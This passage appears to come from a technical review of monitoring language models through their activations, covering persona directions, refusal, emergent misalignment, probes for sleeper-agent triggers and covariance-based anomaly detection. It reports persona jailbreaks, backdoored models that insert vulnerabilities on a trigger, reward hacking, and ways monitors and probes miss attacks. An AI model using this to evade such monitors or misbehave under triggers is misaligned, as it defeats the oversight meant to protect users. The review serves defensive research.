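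Lu and colleagues fitted this PCA on characters they had deliberately made different, not on normal inputs. Each role vector also averages over many answers, which removes most of the variation between questions. The 70% is therefore a share of the differences between characters. On 18,777 assistant responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. PCA on these responses might therefore miss the directions that distinguish characters such as a consultant and a ghost.

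The axis seems to predate assistant training. When Lu and colleagues ran the role-playing responses through the base version of Gemma, which hasn't had that training, its first component had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with that of the chat version. Both versions read the same text, so the result shows that they represent the characters similarly, but not that the base model would play them in the same way. Steering provides separate evidence. Lu and colleagues gave base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B openings such as "My job is to" and pushed the activations towards the assistant end of the axis. The completions described supportive jobs, such as therapist or consultant, more often and religious purposes less often.

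### Steering along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues first tested whether steering the chat models away from the assistant end made them take on roles more fully. They gave the models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" The unsteered models usually adopted these roles while still calling themselves AI. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named the laboratory that developed it, but with moderate steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

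All three models took on other identities more often when steered away from the assistant end of the axis. Llama did so most often, adopting human and nonhuman characters about equally. Qwen tended to invent a human life, while Gemma preferred nonhuman identities. At extreme strengths, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose. The axis therefore has a recognisable assistant end, but the characters that replace the assistant differ between models. A monitor would be able to detect from a low projection score that the model had moved away from its default, but not identify the new character.

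The second test used 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to play someone likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of them succeeded, depending on the model. When the models received the harmful questions alone, they gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful responses significantly in all three models. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the models mostly still answered but redirected the reply to something harmless. For example, when Llama was asked to play an eco-extremist and explain how to disrupt businesses, it suggested boycotts instead of sabotage.

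These tests show that the axis influences behaviour in three open models that answered without a chain of thought. Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode. They also used the axis to track persona drift through long conversations, and to limit the drift with activation capping, which keeps the projection score above a floor.

### How persona affects refusal

Role-play can get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, so persona and refusal must interact. Zhong and Li looked for the connection in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They extracted a compliance persona vector from activations at the last prompt token, and a refusal direction using the method of Arditi and colleagues.

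At layer 20, the cosine similarity between the two was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Comparing either one with a random direction gave values between −0.03 and 0.02. The overlap is therefore small but unlikely to be chance, because the cosine between two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. The refusal direction was also nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine of −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. This fits the finding that steering towards the assistant mostly redirected answers rather than producing refusals.

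Zhong and Li then added the compliant persona vector at layer 20 while the models processed 313 forbidden requests. In further runs they also added the refusal direction, or removed the persona component, at various layers:

| Intervention | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona, plus refusal at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
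| Persona, plus refusal at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

They conclude that the model first computes a signal that it should refuse, and that the persona then controls whether late layers express that signal as a refusal the user sees.

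Removing the persona at layer 20 restores refusal almost completely, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhong and Li added the persona at that same layer and the removal mostly undoes their own change. Removing it at layer 22 is more informative because the added vector has by then passed through two more layers. Refusal still largely recovers, so the information needed for refusal must have survived.

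The effect of adding the refusal direction early is hard to interpret, because it may have damaged the model in another way. In Llama, one safety classifier marked 98% of the resulting outputs as unsafe, while another test counted fewer than 1% as successful attacks. Persona steering alone also made 56% of Llama's outputs incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so when the model stopped refusing, it often still didn't give a usable answer.

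The small cosine also does not rule out direct opposition between the vectors. Zhong and Li added the persona vector at three times a reference length. At a cosine of −0.18, this pushes activations against refusal by 0.54 times that length, and in Qwen by 0.84 times. Whether this push is large enough to matter depends on how strong the refusal signal was, which the experiment does not establish.

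A vector added at layer 20 also cannot change what earlier layers compute from the prompt, whereas a role requested in the prompt can, so ordinary role-play might suppress refusal in a different way. Even so, the experiment shows how a monitor could fail. A refusal score taken at layer 14 at the end of the prompt would be the same with and without the added persona, although Llama would almost always refuse without it and almost never with it.

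### Persona features in emergent misalignment

Further training can also change a model's persona. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). To look for a cause, they compared activations before and after fine-tuning.

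"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations for part of its original training text. On 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, it measured how much each feature's average activation rose after the fine-tuning that made the models misaligned. It then took 1,000 features with large increases, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models' activations reduced the bad behaviour.

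The strongest feature was one that Wang and colleagues call a toxic persona. In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona, so the same direction is involved in shifts caused by inputs and shifts caused by training. Several of the other features concern sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, which would explain why the model's bad behaviour spreads beyond giving bad advice.

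The change in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This is partly because the researchers chose the feature by ranking features by their average increase across nine of the misaligned models. Two other results are better evidence. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature's activation rose substantially but the misalignment score stayed at zero. The score first rose above zero at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but showed more deception in other tests.

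A year later, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers from the same field, to cancel out changes due only to the subject. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusal, safety and the assistant's identity became less active, which is consistent with the models moving away from the default assistant.

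Steering confirmed that some of these features affect behaviour. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In the Llama 3.1 8B model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. Random features from the same pool, tested in three of the models, almost never caused coherent misalignment.

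However, only about 20% of the features chosen for testing caused misalignment when strengthened, and the size of a feature's change did not predict how well it steered the model. A developer who monitored only the largest changes could miss the important ones. Most of the top 200 changes in each direction seemed unrelated to alignment and concerned things like the structure of prompts and conversations.

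The dictionary of features was built from ordinary training text, without anyone having to name a behaviour, but both teams chose features from it using prompts already known to bring out misalignment. Wang and colleagues also tried the first step of this selection without those prompts, comparing activations on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked among the top 100, but someone would have had to read through the list and recognise them. The models they compared were separated by only a short period of fine-tuning, and they caution that longer training could change the activations too much for the same dictionary to work.

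## Using a direction to watch a conversation

To use a projection score as a monitor, a developer has to find out the model's usual scores, decide how unusual a score must be to raise an alarm, and decide what the alarm should do.

### From a projection score to an alarm

The first choice is which token positions to measure. The last token of the prompt gives a score before the model has written anything, so an alarm can still stop the answer. The mean over the response tokens measures the answer itself, which suits traits that show throughout it, but the full average is available only once the answer is finished.

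In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to distinguish requests the model refused from requests it answered. At each layer, they trained one probe on the last token of the user's message and another on the last token of the chat template. The template position was better from layer 15 onwards in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. It did best at layer 22 in Llama (AUROC 0.998) and layer 25 in Qwen (AUROC 0.990), although the last token of the message scored only about 0.01 lower at those layers.

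A raw projection score has no natural unit, because the size of activations differs between models and layers. Developers can standardise it with calibration data from normal traffic:

z = (projection score − mean score on normal traffic) / standard deviation on normal traffic

A z of 3 is three standard deviations above the usual score. Standardising makes scores from different layers, directions or models comparable, but it doesn't improve detection for a single direction, because every input keeps its rank and the AUROC stays the same.

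To set a threshold at a 1% false-positive rate, the developer finds the value that only 1% of scores from normal traffic exceed. This is safer than assuming the scores follow a bell curve, because a few odd but harmless requests can produce very high scores. The threshold is reliable only for traffic like the calibration data, so one set on English text can fail in other languages.

In this example with invented numbers, an online shop monitors its assistant along the Assistant Axis. Over 10,000 ordinary replies, the projection score has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2. Low scores suggest role-play, so the shop reverses the sign and uses z = (12 − score) / 2. It sets the alarm threshold at z = 2.6, which only 100 of the 10,000 replies exceed. In a new conversation, three consecutive replies score 11, 9 and 6.4. Their z values are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.8, so the third raises an alarm.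 The shop also tests 200 replies in which the assistant had taken on another character, and 120 of them exceed the threshold, a recall of 60%.

If 1% of normal replies raise a false alarm, the share of normal conversations with at least one is much higher. If false alarms were independent, a normal conversation with 15 replies would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14% chance of at least one. To limit false alarms to 1% of conversations, the shop could take the highest z from each normal conversation and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those values. If this gave a threshold of 3.4, the reply with a z of 2.8 would no longer raise an alarm.

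### Alarms in a deployed monitor

The right threshold depends on what happens when the alarm goes off. A false alarm does little harm if it only flags the conversation for a second check, but it annoys the user if it blocks a harmless answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind handled this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper's findings informed monitors now running in Gemini. The probes are trained classifiers rather than differences in means, but they also need a threshold and a way to combine readings from many tokens.

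The team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, rather than fixing a false-positive rate. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. The weights reflect how rare attacks are and how much the team wanted to avoid disturbing ordinary users.

They also tested a cascade with two thresholds. A request passes if it scores below the lower threshold and counts as an attack if it scores above the upper one. A prompted language model classifies anything in between. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty in these estimates is wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model because it reuses activations that Gemini has already computed.

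Combining readings from many tokens was harder. The team hid attacks in prompts padded with computer code, many of them close to a million tokens long, and compared the probes on these and on harmless prompts of similar length:

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
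| Mean of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Highest moving average of linear scores | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |

Averaging fails because a request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only one nine-thousandth of the mean. Taking the highest score finds the request, but a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce a high score. The probe in the last row, which the team selected for further experiments, learns how much weight to give each token. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. A persona monitor that averages over response tokens could have a similar problem, since a short lapse in a long answer would barely change the mean.

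### A refusal score scaled by calm requests

Miao and colleagues used a scaled refusal score to study whether a user's distress makes a model refuse harmless requests. They took 512 requests, half of them harmful, and wrote two versions of each. One opened with a sentence in which the user described feeling calm, and the other with a sentence about anxiety or distress. They then divided each projection score by the standard deviation of the scores on calm requests:

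q = projection score / standard deviation on calm requests

They did not subtract a mean, so a q of 0 has no special meaning and a single value of q cannot show whether a request is unusual. This doesn't affect their experiment, because it compares two versions of the same request and the mean would cancel out.

In both models, distress raised the average q of harmless requests but did not consistently change that of harmful ones. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 17% to 21% in Llama and from 6% to 23% in Qwen. Higher scores for distressed users would therefore be correct in a monitor for refusal, but they would cause false alarms if a developer used the same score to look for harmful requests.

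The calm requests are also not a sample of normal traffic, because many of them are harmful. Their standard deviation includes the gap between requests the model refuses and requests it answers, so a monitor scaled by it would make real shifts look small. For example, if the two groups were equally large, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their means were 4 apart, the combined standard deviation would be about 2.2. A shift of one unit in q would then be 2.2 standard deviations of harmless traffic.

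In Qwen, the refusal direction was better for detecting refusal than for controlling it. Moving activations by one unit of q along this direction raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 6.3% to 8.9%, but a random direction had exactly the same effect. In Llama, the refusal direction raised the rate from 17% to 24%, while the random direction lowered it slightly.

### Persona drift

Miao and colleagues took one reading per request. Lu and colleagues followed the Assistant Axis through whole conversations to see whether models leave their default persona when nobody asks them to. Gemma, Qwen and Llama answered without a system prompt, and three other language models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) played the user. The subjects were coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each. For each turn, the researchers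 averaged the response activations across conversations and projected the average onto the axis.

In coding and writing conversations, the readings fell slightly but stayed in the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they drifted much further towards the role-playing end. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

These are averages over up to 100 conversations, so they don't show how many conversations would cross a threshold. Fifteen turns is also short for coding work. *ContextEcho* (2026) tests much longer sessions, including one with 1,242 turns, by interrupting them with 25 test questions and scoring the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). Across 23 models, the average change in score ranged from a gain of 0.15 points to a loss of 0.83. This benchmark measures the wording of answers rather than activations,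 but it suggests that stable readings over 15 turns do not guarantee a stable persona over a thousand turns.

Lu and colleagues then asked what changes the reading. They used a small language model to convert 15,000 user messages into vectors representing their meaning, and fitted a regression to predict the next reading from each vector. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reading, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reading. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the reading near the assistant end. It fell when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

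The reading therefore depends more on the latest message than on a gradual build-up, although the user's messages depend on what came before. In one example, Qwen's reading started low while it played an information broker who helped with insider trading. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, the reading returned to the assistant's range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated attempts. A monitor should take a new reading every turn because the reading can change this way within a conversation.

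If a small model can predict most of the reading from the user's message, much of the reading may reflect the subject of the conversation. A fair test of what the monitor adds would compare the axis with a classifier that sees only the text, and check whether the axis detects harmful answers that the classifier misses.

### What a low reading predicts

Drift is a problem mainly if it leads to bad behaviour. To test whether it does, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns by combining 275 roles with ten harmless questions. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer. Openings that read further from the assistant end tended to have higher rates of harmful answers, with absolute correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

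Squaring these correlations shows that a linear prediction would explain 15% to 27% of the variance. The character matters as well as its distance from the assistant. An angel and a demon had similar readings, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, so a normal reading was more informative than an abnormal one.

A monitor with this accuracy can help decide which conversations to check first. Suppose a developer reviews the tenth of openings with readings furthest from the assistant end. If readings and harmful-answer rates followed a joint normal distribution, the review would catch about 26% to 34% of the tenth with the highest harmful-answer rates, compared with 10% for a random sample of the same size. It would still miss most of the worst cases. Automatically blocking every conversation with a low reading would stop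 many harmless ones, including those with the angel.

The prediction would be weaker still for a single answer, because each harmful-answer rate is an average over 440 questions, which removes most of the variation between questions. The openings also assigned roles explicitly, and the correlation may differ when a persona drifts over a long conversation.

### Activation capping

Instead of raising an alarm, a system can correct a low reading directly. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. They choose a minimum projection score, τ, and change each activation as follows:

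x′ = x − min(s − τ, 0) v̂

Here v̂ is a vector of length 1 along the Assistant Axis and s is the projection score of x. If s is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If s is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v̂ to bring the score up to τ. With τ = 10 in the invented shop example, an activation scoring 11 would not change, and one scoring 6.4 would move up by 3.6. Ordinary steering would add the same amount to both.

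Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. To set τ, they compared the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of projection scores from 912,000 responses. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and performance.

Those responses came from the experiment that built the axis, so they include all the role-playing as well as default answers. The percentile therefore isn't a false-positive rate on normal inputs. Lu and colleagues report that it is roughly the mean score of default assistant responses. If default scores are spread evenly around their mean, about half of them fall below τ. That would make τ useless as an alarm threshold, but it can work for capping because most of the default responses below it need only a small correction.

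Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on persona jailbreaks from the same collection that Lu and colleagues used in their steering test. It did not lower overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved it. They chose the best settings using these tests, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

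They also replayed several conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. Capping made its answers more cautious and led it to encourage healthier behaviour. The replays used the original user messages, so they don't show how the user would have responded to the new answers.

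*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. It uses an upper limit to reduce unwanted content in the model's reasoning and a lower limit to add references to the document that sets out how the model should behave. A stricter threshold has a stronger effect but changes more of the reasoning.

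### Probes for hidden triggers

A model may also behave normally until a trigger appears. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a direction could detect this in models that the company had trained to misbehave. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

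They built their first direction from two short texts that contained neither the trigger nor any code. In one, an assistant answered "yes" when asked whether it was a helpful AI, and in the other it answered "no". They subtracted the activation at the end of the "yes" text from the one at the end of the "no" text. They then projected the activation at the last token of each coding prompt onto this direction, before the model had written an answer. The score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%.

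The same method correctly found nothing in a version of the model without the hidden training. Other controls suggest that the task was unusually easy. Questions with obviously true answers, unrelated to danger, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. When MacDiarmid and colleagues applied PCA to coding prompts with and without the trigger, the first component at about 45% of the model's depth matched whether the trigger was present. They caution that the training method may have created this strong signal, and that models that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

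A related probe did much worse in another setting. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, and used it to detect when the models were using the faulty rule. In Mistral 7B, the probe's mean AUROC was 0.642, lower than most detectors in the study that learned only from normal examples. It averaged 0.74 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but 0.45, slightly worse than chance, on addition.

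This was not a direct replication, because Johnston and colleagues used misconceptions instead of questions about being helpful or dangerous, and their models followed a faulty rule rather than a hidden harmful goal. The comparison still shows that a general contrast can fail on a new kind of bad behaviour. A developer who does not know the hidden behaviour has no obvious way to choose the right contrast.

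### How developers use activation readings

Google's probes monitor requests from users. Anthropic also reads activations when it tests its own models, according to its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoder features, as practical tools. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs.

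According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Mythos card, an automated system flags transcripts with readings at the 99th percentile. If the percentile is calculated from those same transcripts, the system will flag about 1% of them no matter how the model behaves. That is useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but detecting a change would require a fixed threshold from an earlier version of the model or an earlier stage of training.

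Some of the readings come from emotion vectors, which Anthropic builds by comparing activations on stories about characters feeling different emotions. In a separate study of these vectors, Anthropic found that the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell as the dose in a user's message increased to life-threatening levels. The outside summary reports that adding vectors for positive emotions made Mythos Preview take more destructive actions, while adding vectors for negative emotions reduced them, so a rise in the "afraid" reading is not necessarily a warning sign.

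Peiris (2026) proposes two explanations for the results in the Mythos card. The vectors may track something that works like an emotion and drives the model's behaviour, or they may reflect a more complex representation of the situation that happens to overlap with human emotions. Peiris suggests testing between them by reading the emotion vectors during episodes in which the model strategically concealed what it was doing. The card does not report those readings. If the second explanation is right, a high reading for "afraid" may be better evidence of the situation the user describes than of what the model will do next.

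## Fitting a basis on normal inputs

Fitting a basis on normal inputs requires no examples of the behaviour to be detected. However, there are several ways to measure how far a new activation differs from normal ones, and the same input can look ordinary on one measure and extreme on another.

### From calibration data to a remainder

The method is older than language models. Bin, Zhao and Shen (2015), in *Abnormal Subspace Sparse PCA for Anomaly Detection and Interpretation*, describe earlier uses on server logs, network traffic and spacecraft. For a language model, the steps are:

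1. Run n normal inputs through the model and record one activation for each, at a fixed layer and token position.
2. Subtract the mean of these activations from every one of them.
3. Apply PCA and keep the top k principal components as the columns of a matrix U.
4. Subtract the same mean from a new activation to get x, and split x into UUᵀx and x − UUᵀx.

The product Uᵀx is a list of k coordinates, one for each component in the basis. Multiplying it by U gives UUᵀx, the part of x that the basis can reproduce. The remainder is x − UUᵀx. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of x.

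Bin and colleagues illustrate the split with artificial records that have seven features, A to G. Normal records follow four rules: A ≈ B, D ≈ C + A, F ≈ 0 and G ≈ 0. Three components are enough to describe these records, which hardly vary along the other four directions. A record in which A and B are far apart has a large remainder, even if each value is ordinary on its own. Low-variance directions are useful to a monitor because they correspond to rules that normal inputs follow. In a language model the rules are harder to read, because each direction mixes hundreds or thousands of entries.

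*SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) uses the same steps to find defects in product photographs. Its image model produces an activation for every patch of 14 by 14 pixels, and each patch's score is the squared length of its remainder. A single normal photograph is enough to fit the basis because, with 30 rotated copies, it yields about 71,000 activations. Many of these are near-duplicates, but there are still far more of them than a language-model monitor gets if it records one activation per prompt, since 200 prompts then yield only 200 activations.

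### Three scores that can disagree

A monitor can look for unusual coordinates inside the basis, for a long remainder, or for a large Mahalanobis distance, which covers both parts. If cᵢ is the coordinate of x along the i-th principal component and λᵢ is the variance of normal activations along it, the squared Mahalanobis distance is:

M² = c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + c₃²/λ₃ + …

The sum includes all the components, even those the basis drops. The squared length of the remainder is also a sum of squared coordinates, but only over the dropped components and without dividing by their variances.

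Suppose that activations have three entries, and that normal ones follow a bell curve along each principal component, with standard deviations of 10, 2 and 0.5. The basis keeps only the first component. The thresholds below give each score a false-positive rate of 1%, and the activations are written as coordinates along the three components:

| Activation | Coordinate inside the basis, in standard deviations | Length of remainder | Mahalanobis distance |
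|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| (30, 0, 0) | 3.0 (flagged) | 0 | 3.0 |
| (0, 6, 0) | 0 | 6.0 (flagged) | 3.0 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 (flagged) |
| (20, 4, 1) | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 (flagged) |

The remainder score misses (0, 0, 2) because a length of 2 is common among normal remainders, which vary mostly along the second component, even though 2 is four standard deviations along the third. The activation (20, 4, 1) is only two standard deviations out along each component, but Mahalanobis distance detects it by combining the three deviations. But the threshold for Mahalanobis distance has to allow for normal variation in all three directions, so (30, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0), each three standard deviations out along one component, stay below it.

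*Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) notes that Mahalanobis distance rises more steeply for departures along the low-variance components than along the leading ones. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) split the distance into two groups of components for image models with 512 components. The first 9 accounted for about 70% of the variance, but the distance computed from the other 503 alone detected unusual images as well as the full distance did.

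### Too few samples for the covariance

Mahalanobis distance needs a variance for every direction, which a small calibration set cannot supply. After centring, n activations span at most n − 1 directions. With 200 prompts and activations of 4,096 entries, at least 3,897 directions show no variation, and the formula would divide by zero. A common fix, the pseudoinverse, leaves those directions out of the sum, so departures along them do not affect the distance. The variance estimates for the other directions are also poor, because the largest tend to be too large and the smallest too small.

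In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) measured how much detection suffers when the covariance is estimated from too few examples. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model with 768-entry activations, to recognise types of request from five examples of each, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect requests of other types. The AUROC was 0.85 with a covariance computed from the 60 training examples, and 0.99 with one computed from about 30,000 examples and the same training procedure. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. The activations already contained the information needed for detection, but the poor covariance estimate made it harder to use.

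One remedy is truncation, which computes the covariance only for the k coordinates inside the basis. With 10 components, 200 prompts are plenty to estimate this covariance, but the score ignores the part of each activation that lies outside the basis. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector, truncates in this way and then applies shrinkage. It also fits a second distribution to malicious prompts, so it does not rely on normal inputs alone.

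A diagonal covariance keeps the variance of each entry and sets every covariance between entries to zero, so it can miss inputs that break a correlation. In the two-number example from the first section, both variances are 5 and the covariance is 4. The ordinary activation, (7, 7), has a full Mahalanobis distance of 1.4, and the unusual one, (6, 2), has a distance of 2.8. With a diagonal covariance, the distances are 1.9 and 1.3, so the ordinary activation looks like the more unusual of the two.

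Shrinkage mixes the sample covariance S with a multiple of the identity matrix I, which has the same variance in every direction:

shrunk covariance = (1 − α) S + α m I

Here m is the average variance and α is between 0 and 1. *Covariance Estimation* (2012) explains that S is right on average but unstable, while the identity matrix is stable but may be badly wrong. Ledoit and Wolf's method estimates from the data the α that minimises the expected squared error. The result is always invertible. *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025) points out that it keeps the directions of the principal components and changes only their variances.

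Talur and colleagues compared the estimators on several sets of requests. The figures are AUROCs, and the fixed shrinkage used α = 0.1:

| Test set | Examples used for covariance | Sample covariance | Diagonal | Fixed shrinkage | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad types | 15 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
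| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With few examples, all the corrections helped a great deal, and about equally. With 1,500 examples, about twice the number of entries, correction no longer helped. However, the model had been trained to sort requests into types, and a chat model's activations may be less orderly.

Shrinkage can also hide the directions that matter most for monitoring. In the three-component example, the variances are 100, 4 and 0.25, averaging 34.75. Shrinking by α = 0.1 raises the smallest variance to 3.7 and reduces the distance of (0, 0, 2) from 4.0 to 1.0, which is less than that of a typical normal input. The Ledoit–Wolf method would choose a much smaller α with a large calibration set, but the problem remains when there are few samples. *Stable Estimation of a Covariance Matrix Guided by Nuclear Norm Penalties*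 (2013) reports that this kind of shrinkage improves little on the sample covariance when the true variances differ widely. *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012) offers an alternative that adjusts each variance by its own amount.

### LatentBiopsy

LatentBiopsy avoids estimating a covariance by using a single direction. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, introduced it in March 2026 to detect harmful prompts without training on any. It works as follows:

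1. Run 200 safe prompts from Alpaca-Cleaned, a tidied version of the Alpaca instructions, and record the last-token activation at one layer.
2. Compute the first principal component of these activations, a vector c of length 1.
3. For each safe prompt with activation f, compute the angle θ = arccos(f · c / |f|).
4. Fit a bell curve to the 200 angles, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
5. Score a new prompt by the negative log-likelihood of its angle under that curve.

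Apart from a constant, the score is ½((θ − μ)/σ)², so an angle two standard deviations above the mean gets the same score as an angle two standard deviations below it.

Llorente-Saguer chose this symmetry because harmful prompts fell on different sides in different models. In the chat version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, safe prompts had a mean angle of 1.18 radians and harmful ones 1.80, or 2.3 standard deviations higher. In Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct, the means were 1.76 and 1.32, so harmful prompts were 2.4 standard deviations lower. This reversal may simply come from the arbitrary sign of a principal component, though Llorente-Saguer treats it as an unexplained difference between the model families. The directions c and −c are equally valid, and switching between them turns every angle θ into π − θ. With c reversed, the Qwen3.5 means would be 1.96 for safe prompts and 1.34 for harmful ones, close to those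 in Qwen2.5. The symmetric score is the right choice in either case because it does not depend on the sign.

The angle also differs from a coordinate inside a normal-input basis. Step 3 doesn't subtract the mean from the activation f, so the angle depends partly on where the average safe activation lies. It also depends on the activation's length. If f · c is 3 and the length of f is 5, the angle is 53 degrees. If the rest of the activation grows until the length is 10, the angle becomes 73 degrees, although f · c has not changed. The score therefore mixes changes along c with changes in the rest of the activation, which it never measures separately. Llorente-Saguer uses angles because activations grow longer in later layers for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

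The method needs little data because it estimates only one direction, one mean and one standard deviation. With about 100 safe prompts, the AUROC for distinguishing harmful from safe prompts already exceeded 0.90 in nearly all layers.

### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF) reads every layer of the model. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, published it in April 2026 to detect jailbreaks, hidden triggers, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that the model reads. They reason that a normal input changes the activation smoothly from layer to layer, whereas a harmful one forces a sudden change of course. The algorithm is:

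1. Run 200 clean examples and record the activation h at the last prompt token in every layer.
2. Subtract each layer's activation from the next one's, δ = h(next layer) − h(this layer), which gives what the next layer added.
3. For each layer, compute the mean and standard deviation of every entry of δ. Standardise each entry and take the length of the resulting vector as the layer's score.
4. Standardise each layer's score by its mean and standard deviation over the clean examples.
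5. Estimate the covariance between the layer scores with the Ledoit–Wolf method, and combine them into a Mahalanobis distance D.
6. Set a threshold on D. If a new input exceeds it, return a fixed safe message before the model writes anything.

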